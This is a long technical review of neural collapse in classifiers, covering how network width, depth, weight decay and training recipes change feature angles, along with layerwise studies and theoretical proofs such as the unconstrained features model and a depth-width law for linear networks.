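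In the ResNets with two linear layers per block, Súkeník and colleagues divided the weight decay by the number of blocks, so deeper networks also had weaker regularisation. The networks with one linear layer per block had the same weight decay at every depth and showed the same trend, so changes in weight decay cannot explain it there. Some runs were unstable, and the averages exclude those that had not converged. If deeper networks failed to converge more often, the curves could make depth look somewhat better than it is.

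Deeper networks can also fail to collapse when the training settings do not suit them. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (2025) compares cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, a loss that scores each class separately, over 100 epochs without data augmentation. With stochastic gradient descent, the 18-layer ResNet collapsed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the 50-layer ResNet did not collapse on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the 50-layer network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but its scores still varied enormously from image to image. On CIFAR-100, it barely learned, reaching 2.5% training accuracy with cross-entropy. These failures reflect the difficulty of training the larger network with those settings more than the geometry it would finally reach.

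There is less evidence on transformer classifiers. Rupa trained one small vision transformer on MNIST, and its trace ratio levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021, or about 10 to 12 degrees. A single model size cannot show a trend. Rupa also trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, but it did not collapse with any of three optimiser settings. The width and depth sweeps therefore do not show what happens with a hundred classes or more.

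### One network size can have very different angles

Comparisons of network size need to hold other training settings fixed, because several experiments show that these settings can also change the angles. Li and colleagues trained the same 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, changing only the scale factor, which multiplies the cosines between the normalised features and head weights before the softmax. With a factor of 2, training accuracy was 99.97% and the average cosine between features of the same class was 0.998, an angle of about 4 degrees. With a factor of 16, training accuracy was 100% and the cosine was 0.72, or about 44 degrees. The average angle between classes fell from 96 to 78 degrees. Networks with the same architecture can therefore fit the training set almost equally well and still have very different feature angles.

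The scores in that paper show a clear trend, but the exact angles they imply for the largest factors are not reliable. At a factor of 64 with cross-entropy, they imply an average cosine of 0.53 within classes and 0.56 between them. This is impossible for features of length one in classes of equal size, because the average cosine within classes equals the average squared length of the class means, and the average dot product of two different class means cannot exceed that.

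The scale factor also controls how quickly features collapse. Li and colleagues trained the ResNet on MNIST until every feature was within about 5 degrees of its class's weight vector. Under cross-entropy, this took 77 epochs with a factor of 6 and 2,083 epochs with a factor of 9.5. Widening Rupa's networks eightfold had a far smaller effect. In an ordinary network, the feature's length times the weight vector's length plays the same role as the scale factor. Two networks of different size could therefore collapse at different speeds just because one produces longer features. Li and colleagues suspect that weak weight decay slows collapse by allowing long features.

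Rupa's weight-decay sweep measured this effect in one architecture, the five-layer network of width 512. The network collapsed after 290 epochs with weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and after 380 with 10⁻⁵. This 90-epoch difference is larger than the 73-epoch delay from shrinking the network to width 128. With 5 × 10⁻⁴, none of the three seeds collapsed, and the trace ratio stalled at about 0.03, or 14 degrees. Súkeník and colleagues' networks collapsed with weight decay ten times stronger than that, so the effect of a given setting does not necessarily carry over to another architecture and loss. Rupa suggests that deeper networks may collapse more slowly because weight decay accumulates over more layers, and proposes a test that holds the total constant across depths. Until someone runs it, the depth sweep cannot separate the effect of depth from that of total regularisation.

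The choice of data augmentation and optimiser can even reverse the ranking of two network sizes. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* reports two scores for the features of CIFAR-10 test images: compactness (how close together the features of one class are) and distinctiveness (how far apart the classes are). Higher is better for both. The table shows the networks trained with cross-entropy. Every recipe included random crops and flips, and "mixing" means the recipe also blended pairs of training images and their labels, using Mixup and CutMix.

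| Recipe | Compactness, 18 layers | Compactness, 50 layers | Distinctiveness, 18 layers | Distinctiveness, 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 85.4 | 83.5 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| Gradient descent with mixing | 81.5 | 85.6 | 20.9 | 20.3 |
| AdamW | 85.5 | 85.5 | 26.9 | 23.3 |
| AdamW with mixing | 89.3 | 95.3 | 33.1 | 37.8 |

The smaller network was more compact under plain gradient descent, the larger one was more compact with mixing, and the two tied under plain AdamW. Changing the recipe moved the 50-layer network's compactness by up to 12 points, while changing the size moved compactness by at most 6. On CIFAR-100, the two sizes differed in compactness by 1.5 points or less under every recipe. The table gives one value per setting and no spread over seeds, so small differences may be noise. Going from 18 to 50 layers also quadruples the feature dimension, so even a consistent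 difference would not be an effect of depth alone.

Training length is easier to control. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) extended the training of a 9-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, to as many as 2,000 epochs. The collapse measures generally fell further, but the trend with weight decay stayed the same. Training the networks in Rupa's width sweep for longer would show whether the difference between narrow and wide networks also lasts or disappears once the narrow ones catch up.

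### Similar features need not have similar angles

Earlier studies of network size tested whether wide and narrow networks learn the same features. This is related to how their angles differ, but it is a separate question. Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep networks using centred kernel alignment, a score that compares the centred dot products between all pairs of inputs in one layer with those in another. A score of 1 means the two sets match up to scale, so the centred angles match too. A lower score means the geometry differs, but it does not show which network's classes are more tightly clustered.

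In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) asked whether many narrow networks together can reproduce the features of one wide network. They used VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a small transformer on a text classification task. They shrank every layer by the same fraction, trained several narrow copies from different random weights, and joined the copies' features. Together, the copies had at least as many parameters as the wide network. They used regression to predict each of the wide network's features from the joined set. For comparison, they predicted one wide network's features from those of another trained from different random weights.

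Networks half as wide came close to this benchmark, while those an eighth or a sixteenth as wide did much worse. The wide network could not fully reproduce the narrow networks' features either, and a linear classifier trained on the joined narrow features was less accurate than one trained on the wide network's features. Width therefore changes what a network represents, but these results do not show how it changes the angles between features. Regression allows any linear mixture of features, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, changing the angles without making the prediction worse.

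Duzgun and colleagues also cite a 2018 finding by Morcos and colleagues that different networks learn more similar last-layer features when they are wider. We would expect this if wider networks were closer to neural collapse, because any two fully collapsed networks trained on the same classes have the same centred angles. But wide networks could resemble each other for other reasons, so the finding is only weak evidence that their classes are tighter.

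### Angles in a family of pretrained vision models

The most direct measurements of cosines between class means across a wide range of network sizes come from networks that were not trained as classifiers. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) measured the features of DINOv3, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. They grouped the features of ImageNet images by class, without any further training. For each class, they computed a radius, which is the typical distance of its features from the class mean divided by the length of that mean. They also computed the cosine between the class mean and the mean of its strongest rival, the class towards whose mean its features vary most.

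The table gives both as angles. The same-class angle is approximate because it is calculated from the average radius R using cos ≈ 1/(1 + R²). Accuracy is the share of images whose feature had a larger dot product with the mean of the correct class than with any other class mean, after scaling every mean to length one.

| Model | Parameters | Average radius | Approximate same-class angle | Angle between class mean and strongest rival | Accuracy |
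|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 1.68 | 75° | 55° | 70.6% |
| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 1.60 | 74° | 56° | 73.8% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 1.52 | 72° | 57° | 79.4% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 1.39 | 70° | 63° | 84.5% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1.29 | 68° | 76° | 85.5% |
| ViT-7B | 7 billion | 1.50 | 72° | 73° | 85.5% |

As the parameter count grew fortyfold from the smallest model to ViT-H+, the angle between images of the same class narrowed by only about 7 degrees, while the angle to the most easily confused class widened by 21. In the smaller models, two images of one class are further apart than two class means, which is possible because averaging removes most of the scatter. None of the models was close to collapse, which is unsurprising because they were trained without labels. The trend may not hold for classifiers trained with labels.

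The trend also stops at the largest model in the family, ViT-7B. It has more than eight times as many parameters as ViT-H+, but its features were looser within each class, the strongest rival classes were slightly closer, and its accuracy was the same.

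## How does the geometry change from layer to layer?

In a trained classifier, features of the same class usually get closer together from one layer to the next. This does not by itself show that deeper networks collapse more, because a later layer of one network differs from the last layer of a deeper network. The fifth layer of a five-layer network feeds the head directly, while the fifth layer of a ten-layer network has five more layers after it, so its classes need not be well separated yet. Layerwise studies freeze one trained network and measure its features at every layer, whereas the width and depth sweeps compared the last layers of separately trained networks. Some layerwise studies repeat their measurements at several depths, which shows how far the two comparisons agree.

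### Classes gather early and spread apart later

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the hidden layers of three kinds of classifier: a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 4,096 units, an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet. They trained each into the terminal phase with a squared-error loss and no augmentation. Their datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), which have ten classes each, and CIFAR-100, which has 100.

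In most of these networks, the scatter within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the cosines between centred class means kept approaching the simplex value up to the last layer. Most of the clustering within classes therefore happened in the early layers, and the classes continued to spread apart in the later ones. Networks with Tanh or LeakyReLU non-linearities behaved similarly.

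The levelling off is less certain than the spreading. Parker and colleagues used the original covariance measure, which can change with the number of features in a layer. That number varies from layer to layer in the VGG and the ResNet, so part of the levelling off could come from the measure. The fully connected network does not have this problem, because all its hidden layers are equally wide. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained networks of the same design and found that the measure kept falling with depth. At the last hidden layer, it was two to three orders of magnitude below its value before training.

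CIFAR-100 was an exception in the work of Parker and colleagues. Its within-class scatter did not fall much during training, and the values were noisy.

In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) measured the within-class share of the total variance, which does not depend on the length of the feature vector. They called a layer collapsed if this share was below 0.2. That corresponds to a trace ratio of 0.25, or an angle of about 37 degrees between features of the same class, so a "collapsed" layer can still be far from the limit. They trained fully connected networks, plain convolutional networks and ResNets on the same four ten-class datasets. In each network, every layer beyond a certain depth met the criterion.

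In the collapsed layers, the nearest-class-mean rule was about as accurate as the whole network. The class means came close to a simplex only in the deepest layers and were still unevenly spaced in the first collapsed layers, especially in the convolutional networks. Parker and colleagues found the same order, with classes becoming tight first and evenly spaced later.

Rangamani and colleagues also tested whether the collapsed layers need training. In ten-layer fully connected networks, they fixed the weights of the top layers as simplex ETFs and trained only the layers below. In a hidden layer, such a matrix does little more than subtract the average over all units from each unit's value. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but extending the fixed part into layers 2 to 6 did. On these easy datasets, the lower layers did nearly all the learning needed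 for accuracy.

### A constant factor per layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a more regular pattern. Their measure, separation fuzziness, is K times the original covariance measure. They write D₀ for its value on the raw inputs and Dₗ for its value after l layers. In fully trained networks, they found that

Dₗ ≈ cˡ D₀,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Each layer therefore multiplies the fuzziness by the same factor, and a plot of its logarithm against the layer number is a straight line. For fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST with 4, 8 and 20 layers and three optimisers, the correlation between the two was between −0.997 and −1.000.

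He and Su's experiments were small, with 1,000 training images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels and hidden layers of 100 units. The input and every hidden layer therefore had 100 dimensions, which makes the measure comparable across layers. They also chose the learning rate that made the final plot straightest, from seven candidates for gradient descent and five for Adam, so part of the near-perfect fit reflects that choice.

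The straight line appears only after long training. Before training, the fuzziness may rise from layer to layer, and early in training the bottom layers improve first. In the 20-layer network, the line appeared at about epoch 100, but the fuzziness of the last layer did not settle until after epoch 400.

Adding layers changes the constant c. For the 20-layer network trained with Adam, c was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. Over the 19 steps to the last hidden layer, it fell to 0.818¹⁹, or about 2% of its starting value. The 8-layer network finished with even lower fuzziness after only seven steps, so its c had to be below about 0.58.

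The same numbers show that treating a middle layer as a small network can be misleading. After seven layers, the 20-layer network still had about 25% of its original fuzziness, while the 8-layer network, whose seventh layer was its last hidden layer, had less than 2.2%. Training had spread the reduction in fuzziness across each network's available layers.

He and Su found that final fuzziness was lowest at 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. They suggest that layers beyond these depths mainly make the network harder to train. In the depth sweep of Súkeník and colleagues, by contrast, collapse kept strengthening up to 34 blocks. Those networks trained for 5,000 epochs instead of 600 and had residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train. The best depth may therefore depend on how well the training procedure handles deep networks, as well as on the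 data.

Width mattered mainly in very narrow networks. Networks with 20 units per layer did not separate the classes well, and He and Su suggest that adding units may not help once a network is wide enough. They also found that networks did better with wide layers near the input and narrow ones near the output than the reverse.

The law did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values over a batch of inputs. In small residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it was less clear in an 18-layer ResNet. It did not hold for the language model BERT, which He and Su suggest is because BERT learns features of individual words or word pieces, while the two measured the separation of whole sentences.

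### Effective depth

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how many of its layers a network needs to separate the training classes. At each layer, they assigned every training image to the class with the nearest mean. They defined the effective depth as the first layer at which this rule mislabels at most a fraction ε of the images, or the full depth L if no layer qualifies.

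They then trained networks of different depths on the same data. On CIFAR-10, they trained convolutional networks with 400 channels per layer for 500 epochs, using cross-entropy loss. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-mean rule classified nearly all training images correctly from the eighth layer onward. Adding more layers left the effective depth almost unchanged. The same held on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with five random initialisations for each setting. As the networks grew deeper, the rule's accuracy at any given layer also approached a fixed value.

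This suggests that extra layers are added on top of features that are already separable. By this measure, a middle layer of a deep network closely resembles the same layer of a deeper one, provided both networks are deep enough. This is hard to reconcile with He and Su's law, under which adding layers reduces the progress made by each of the others and moves the point of separation to a later layer. The studies differ in architecture, width, amount of data and learning rate, any of which could explain the discrepancy. They also measure different things, since the nearest-mean rule can reach 100% accuracy while the features are still widely scattered.

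Galanti and colleagues give an example in which the nearest-class-mean rule separates two classes without collapse. Suppose the features of each class lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, with the circles centered at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Every feature is closer to its own class mean than to the other, except at the single point where the circles touch, which can be ignored. But the average squared distance from a feature to its class mean is 1, and so is the squared distance from each mean to the midpoint between them. The trace ratio is therefore 1, which is far from collapse.

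In the experiments, deeper networks had more collapsed features on both training and test images, but the first layer with separable features stayed in the same position. Extra layers can therefore tighten the angles without changing the effective depth.

Effective depth depends on the task. When the researchers replaced 10% or 25% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the effective depth of a ten-layer network rose from 5 to 6, with 2% errors allowed. On MNIST, with a narrower network and 1% errors allowed, randomizing only 2% of the labels raised it from 5 to 10. The networks still fitted the corrupted MNIST labels and separated the classes at the last hidden layer, so the last layer alone would not have shown the difference. Similarly, Parker and colleagues found that the nearest-mean rule matched the network's output in fairly shallow layers for MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final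 layers for CIFAR-100.

### Does the linear or the non-linear part of a layer tighten the classes?

Each layer of these networks multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a non-linearity such as ReLU. He and Su argue that the non-linearity is essential to their law, because linear transformations leave the fuzziness roughly unchanged. Stretching the features along the direction that separates two class means also stretches the scatter along it, so the ratio of scatter to separation stays the same.

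However, the angles depend on all the scatter, including scatter in directions where the class means do not differ. A weight matrix can shrink those directions and keep the ones that separate the means, which reduces the trace ratio and the within-class angle even if the fuzziness hardly changes.

In the collapsed layers of the fully connected networks and ResNets that Rangamani and colleagues measured, the weight matrices amplified ten directions, one for each class, far more than the rest and by nearly equal amounts. These directions lined up with the differences between class means. The pattern was weaker in the convolutional networks.

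Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) tested the two parts separately in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*. Any weight matrix can be split into a rotation of the input, a stretch along the new axes and a second rotation. In networks trained from small initial weights, the first rotation and the stretch produced most of the reduction in within-class variability.

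They found a sharper division in Deep Recursive Feature Machines, networks built one layer at a time without backpropagation. Each layer fits a simple predictor to the current features, applies a linear map that emphasises the directions to which the predictor's output is most sensitive, and then applies an untrained random map with a non-linearity. After 18 layers, the features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were close to complete collapse. The linear map produced all of the reduction in within-class variability, and the random map slightly increased it.

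### Why each layer of a linear network has the same effect

If the linear part causes much of the tightening, it is reasonable to look for an exact rule in networks with no non-linearity. A deep linear network can compute only a linear function of its input, but its layers still change the geometry of the features. Gawade and colleagues derived their depth-width law for these networks under two main assumptions.

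To model training, the theory treats the weights as random instead of following one run of gradient descent. It starts from a bell-shaped prior distribution that favours small weights and updates it using the training labels, which it assumes contain a little noise. It then finds the most probable kernel at each layer. A kernel is a table of the dot products between the features of every pair of training inputs, and it is enough to calculate the trace ratio.

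The second assumption is that the inputs are symmetric between samples and between classes. Their kernel then contains only three different numbers: the dot product of an input with itself, with another input of its class, and with an input of a different class. Points scattered randomly around class centres of equal length and spacing satisfy this assumption on average, but any particular sample satisfies it only approximately.

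Under this symmetry, the within-class variance λ_W and the between-class variance λ_B, each per direction, are enough to describe the geometry at layer l. The trace ratio is λ_W/λ_B multiplied by the factor K(n−1)/(K−1), which is the same at every layer. The class means already form a perfect simplex at the input, so the law describes only how the classes tighten. The within-class scatter is perpendicular to the directions separating the means, so the original covariance measure would be zero at every layer, including the input. Detecting any change requires a measure that counts all the scatter, such as the trace ratio.

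The trace ratio falls by a constant factor for the following reason:

1. Going forward, each layer multiplies λ_W by g·f_W and λ_B by g·f_B. The number g comes from the prior and is the same for both, so it cancels in the trace ratio.
2. The labels exert a pull on the variances, which the theory calculates backwards from the output. From one layer to the next, the pull on each variance is divided by the same factor that multiplies the variance.
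3. The product of each variance and its pull, q, is therefore the same at every layer.
4. The factor f depends only on this product and the width: f = 1 + 2q/N. It must then also be the same at every layer.

After l layers, the trace ratio is therefore its initial value times (f_W/f_B)ˡ.

When the assumed label noise is small, f_W ≈ 1 − K/N and f_B ≈ 1 + (r − K)/N. Here r is n divided by the between-class variance at the last hidden layer, so it is large when that variance is small compared with what is needed to fit the labels. Within-class variance shrinks relative to the prior at every layer, while between-class variance grows if r > K and shrinks if r < K. In both cases the trace ratio falls by a fraction of about r/N per layer.

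A wider layer's kernel changes less because of the N in the denominator. The kernel is an average over the layer's N units, and the prior penalizes changes to that average more strongly as N grows. The influence of the labels does not grow in the same way.

### The wide limit

The value of r is not known in advance, because it depends on what the layers do to the between-class variance. Let a be the value that r would have if the labels had no effect on the hidden layers. The data and the prior determine a. The factors f_B accumulated over L layers then link the two:

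a = r(1 + (r − K)/N)ᴸ.

If depth and width grow together with t = L/N held fixed, the equation becomes a = r·e^((r−K)t). Multiplying both sides by t·e^(Kt) gives

(rt)·e^(rt) = a·t·e^(Kt).

The Lambert function W₀(z) is defined, for positive z, as the number x that solves x·eˣ = z. So rt = W₀(a t e^(Kt)). The trace ratio falls by a total factor of e^(−rt), which gives the law:

final trace ratio / initial trace ratio = exp[−W₀(a t e^(Kt))].

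For small t, this is approximately 1 − at.

With five classes (K = 5), a = 10, 16 hidden layers and width N = 256, t = 16/256 = 0.0625. The argument of W₀ is 10 × 0.0625 × e^0.3125 = 0.854, and W₀(0.854) ≈ 0.512, so the remaining fraction is e^(−0.512), or about 60%. With N = 512, t halves to 0.03125, the argument falls to 0.365, W₀ is about 0.277, and about 76% remains. The wider network therefore compresses less at the same depth.

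The table extends the example to other sizes. The last column uses the formula cos ≈ 1/(1 + ρ) and assumes that the inputs have a trace ratio of 1 (a same-class angle of 60 degrees).

| Depth L | Width N | t = L/N | Trace ratio remaining | Same-class angle at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.031 | 76% | 55° |
| 16 | 512 | 0.031 | 76% | 55° |
| 16 | 256 | 0.063 | 60% | 51° |
| 32 | 512 | 0.063 | 60% | 51° |
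| 32 | 256 | 0.125 | 40% | 44° |

The example also distinguishes a layer's position from the network's depth. At layer 8 of the 16-layer network with width 256, about 77% of the initial ratio remains, because two equal reductions to 77% leave about 60%. At the last layer of a separate 8-layer network with the same width, 76% remains. In this example, the middle layer of the deeper network is a good guide to the last layer of the shallower one, but the gap is much larger in He and Su's experiments.

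The result depends strongly on a. In the symmetric example that Gawade and colleagues used for their main plots, a is about 1.4. With that value, a 16-layer network would keep about 90% of the initial ratio at width 256 and 95% at width 512. Making the classes more distinct can raise or lower a. Reducing the noise around fixed class centres raises a and makes each layer compress more. Moving the centres further apart lowers a, because the inputs already have more of the variance needed to fit the labels.

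### How trained networks compare with the law

Gawade and colleagues first checked their formulas against a numerical solution of the full kernel equations for widths from 64 to 512, and the two agreed to within 0.004%. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test the theory, because both results are derived from it.

A stronger check used ten trained linear networks, each with 16 hidden layers of width 256. The data were 40 points from four random clouds, so they were only approximately symmetric. The networks were trained by gradient descent with added noise, which over time samples weights from the distribution in the theory. The trace ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first few layers, then fell by the predicted factor per layer. This supports the constant factor but does not test the role of L/N, because all ten networks had the same depth and width. The prior in this test halved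 the variance at nearly every layer, which made the value of a far larger than in the worked example.

The team also trained networks with three hidden layers of width 256 and a smooth non-linearity, the error function. They placed four class centres at opposite ends of two perpendicular axes, which breaks the symmetry because some centres are further apart than others. The constant-factor law does not apply in this case, so they compared the networks with an approximate solution of the more general equations. The trace ratio, the unevenness of the class means and the misalignment with a fitted classifier all fell with depth, as predicted. The agreement was best at the first hidden layer, and deeper layers collapsed more than the theory predicted.

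The wide limit may also fail when there are many training examples. The underlying theory assumes that width grows while depth stays fixed, and small errors could build up over many layers. Related work on deep linear networks with one output finds that, for large training sets, their behaviour is controlled by the ratio of depth times the number of examples to width. The number of examples does not appear in this way in the depth-width law, and Gawade and colleagues leave open whether trained networks follow the law when this ratio is not small. With only ten examples per class, the ratio would be about 3 for the 16-layer network of width 256 in the worked example. An ordinary image dataset has thousands of times more examples, so the law's numbers should not be applied directly to image classifiers.

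## Why does training drive large networks towards neural collapse?

The training loss has no term for feature angles. Collapse appears because weight decay penalises large weights, and a collapsed arrangement of features often fits the labels with the smallest weights. The best-known argument for this ignores every layer below the penultimate features, so it cannot explain differences between small and large networks. Newer proofs include the data, the layers and the optimiser, and network size plays a different role in each proof.

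### The unconstrained features model

The unconstrained features model treats the feature of each training image as a set of free numbers, which training can adjust directly, like the weights of the head. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the loss is

(1/Kn) Σₖ Σᵢ CE(W hₖ,ᵢ + b, k) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

CE is the cross-entropy loss, hₖ,ᵢ is the feature of the i-th image of class k, and H collects all Kn features. ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the three λs set the strength of the penalties.

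The model assumes that a large enough network can approximate any function, and so can map each training image to any point in feature space. The penalty on features stands in for weight decay on the layers the model leaves out, since small weights and bounded inputs also keep features short. Zhu and colleagues tested this substitution by training an 18-layer ResNet with penalties on only the features and head. Its features collapsed much as they do under ordinary weight decay, and it was almost as accurate on test images, with 99.57% against 99.60% on MNIST and 77.92% against 78.42% on CIFAR-10.

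### Why the features of a class merge

Suppose the features of class k are scattered. Averaging them always lowers the loss:

1. Keep the head fixed and move every feature of the class to the class mean μₖ.
2. The scores are linear in the features, so each image now gets the average of the old scores. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, which means that the loss at an average is never higher than the average of the losses. The cross-entropy term therefore cannot rise.
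3. Before the move, the squared lengths of the features added up to n‖μₖ‖² + Σᵢ‖hₖ,ᵢ − μₖ‖². Afterwards they add up to n‖μₖ‖². The penalty falls by λ_H/2 times the scatter.

Any arrangement with scatter can therefore be improved, so a global minimum has no scatter. For example, the squared lengths of the features (3, 1) and (3, −1) add up to 20, while those of two copies of their mean, (3, 0), add up to 18.

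The third step matters most for the angles. Features that differ only in directions perpendicular to every weight vector have identical scores, so cross-entropy does not pull them together. Only the penalty removes this scatter. A real network has no direct penalty on its features, so a proof for real networks has to find something else that removes it.

### Why the class means spread out evenly

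Once each class has a single feature hₖ, a similar argument determines the angles between classes. The cross-entropy for class k is log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₖ)), where z are the scores and the sum is over the wrong classes j. The exponential is convex, so for a given average gap between the right score and the wrong ones, the loss is lowest when all the wrong scores are equal. For the same reason, the average loss over classes is lowest when every class has the same gap.

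The biases cancel in the average gap over all classes, which is 1/(K−1) times the sum of (wₖ − w̄)·hₖ, where w̄ is the average weight vector. For a given total squared length of weights and features, this sum is largest when the weight vectors add up to zero and each feature is the same multiple of its class's weight vector.

Together, these conditions leave only one shape. Equal wrong scores mean that wₖ has the same dot product with every other weight vector, and equal gaps force all the lengths to match. Equally long, equally spaced vectors that add up to zero form a simplex ETF. (This assumes equal biases, which Zhu and colleagues prove for the minimum.)

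Their theorem states that if the classes are of equal size and the feature dimension d is at least K, every global minimum has this form, with hₖ,ᵢ = √(λ_W/(λ_H n))·wₖ. They also proved that if d is larger than K, every other point where the gradient is zero is a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost never gets stuck at such a point, so it should find a simplex in this model.

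If the penalties are too strong, the loss is lowest when all features and weights are zero. For a squared-error version of the model, *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives the threshold as √(λ_W λ_H) = 1 in its scaling of the penalties. Below the threshold, the strength of the penalties changes the length of the features but not their angles. The model therefore predicts complete collapse at any positive weight decay below the threshold. That does not match Rupa's experiments, in which strong weight decay left features of the same class about 14 degrees apart.

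### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the images, so its prediction is the same for photographs of dogs and for random noise with random labels. It also leaves out hidden width, depth and layer type. The only measure of size that matters is the feature dimension d, which only needs to be large enough. The model therefore describes where a sufficiently flexible network should end up, but not how close a network of a given size gets or whether a wider one gets closer.

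Tirer and colleagues restore some of this by adding the penalty (β/2Kn)‖H − H₀‖² to the squared-error model. It penalizes the features H for moving away from a fixed matrix H₀, which represents the features at an earlier layer. When β is large, the layers between H₀ and H can change the features only slightly, so they interpret 1/β as the complexity of those layers.

With the head fixed, the effect on the scatter follows directly from setting the gradient to zero. Along a direction that the head multiplies by σ, each feature's deviation from its class mean shrinks by the factor

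β/(β + λ_H + σ²).

Suppose λ_H = 0.01 and the head has σ = 1 along the directions it uses and σ = 0 elsewhere. With β = 1, deviations shrink by half along the directions the head uses but by only 1% along the others. With β = 0.01, they shrink by 99% along the directions the head uses and by half along the others. More flexible layers therefore tighten the classes more, but some scatter always remains, as it does in real networks.

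Tirer and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the trace ratio when the head also adapts. Whenever the earlier layer's features H₀ are not already collapsed, the optimised features have a lower trace ratio than H₀. Their analysis focuses on large β, where each step changes the features only a little.

### When the data prevent collapse

Hong and Ling kept the images and asked whether a small ReLU network could produce collapsed features at all. Their result for two-layer networks, which does not depend on width, has a simple explanation. ReLU features cannot be negative, so the class means can be orthogonal only if no hidden unit responds to two classes. Each active unit must therefore give the same positive output for every training image of one class, and zero for all the others. Since a unit applies a ReLU to one weighted sum of the pixels, each class k needs a vector vₖ with

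vₖ·x = 1 for every training image x of class k, and vₖ·x ≤ 0 for every other training image.

If no such vector exists, adding units does not help, because every unit must meet the same condition. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit and 784 pixels per image, which gives about 6,000 equations in 784 unknowns. These equations almost certainly have no exact solution, so a two-layer network of any width cannot collapse completely on MNIST.

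A vector vₖ always exists if the Kn training images are linearly independent, which requires at least Kn pixels. Hong and Ling showed that fewer pixels are enough when the images form random clouds around class centres. About n(K+1)/2 pixels are enough even if the clouds overlap heavily, and the number can be close to n if the classes are well separated.

An extra hidden layer removes the obstacle. A wide first layer with random weights maps each image to a vector with many more entries than the image has pixels. If the layer's width is at least of the order of Kn·log(Kn), multiplied by a factor that depends on the data, these vectors are linearly independent and the second layer can collapse them. The required width therefore grows with the size of the training set.

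Hong and Ling tested this on 5,000 Fashion-MNIST images, using three-layer networks with a fixed random first layer of 2,500 to 20,000 units. After 100,000 epochs, the wider networks were more collapsed and their class means were closer to orthogonal. Even at 20,000 units, the class means differed from the ideal arrangement by a relative error of about 10⁻³. These proofs penalise the features directly, as the unconstrained model does, so they don't establish what ordinary weight decay would do.

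### A proof for trained wide networks

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gave the first proof that covers the whole of training with ordinary weight decay. Their networks have any number of non-linear layers followed by at least two linear ones, and they train on squared error. The proof first shows that three properties of a trained network imply small within-class scatter:

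- The outputs are close to the labels.
- The weights and features are bounded.
- Neighbouring linear layers are balanced, which means that Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ ≈ WₗWₗᵀ.

If the outputs fit the labels, all images of a class have nearly the same output. Any remaining scatter in their features must then lie in directions that the head ignores, because scatter in the directions it uses would show up in the outputs. Cross-entropy alone could not remove this scatter in the unconstrained model. The proof needs two linear layers to rule it out, because when the last two layers are balanced, the second-to-last layer can produce features only in the directions that the last layer uses.

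Weight decay balances the layers. With small steps, the gradient of the fitting error changes Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ and WₗWₗᵀ by the same amount, so it preserves any initial difference between them. Weight decay shrinks both matrices and makes this difference decay exponentially.

Evenly spread class means also require bounded conditioning. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero stretch, so it equals 1 when the matrix stretches all the directions it uses equally. If the linear layers are balanced, the last layer's condition number is the condition number of their product, raised to the power 1/L₂, where L₂ is the number of linear layers. For example, if the product's condition number is 100, the last layer's is 10 with two linear layers, 3.2 with four and 1.8 with eight. As the last layer's condition number approaches 1, the class means line up with the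 head and become orthogonal, so they form a simplex after centring.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the conditioning stays bounded at global minima and in some layers of networks that remain stable at large learning rates. The argument from stability is incomplete because it requires a learning rate of about 1/L₂, while their proof that the scatter vanishes requires one that shrinks exponentially with depth.

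The proof uses width only to guarantee that gradient descent fits the training set. The first hidden layer must have at least as many units as there are training images (50,000 for CIFAR-10), and no later layer may be wider than the one before it. The non-linearity must be smooth, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, and the initial weights must meet a condition on their size. Jacot and colleagues point out that any other assumptions that guarantee a good fit would also work. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect tighter angles from a network of width 100,000 than from one of width 50,000.

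Their experiments support the role their proof gives to the linear layers. They added one to five linear layers to a fully connected network on MNIST and one to six to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and trained for up to 5,000 epochs. More linear layers brought the class means closer to orthogonal in the last layer but had little effect on the trace ratio. Ordinary classifiers have a single linear layer after the last ReLU, so the proof does not cover them, although they collapse in practice.

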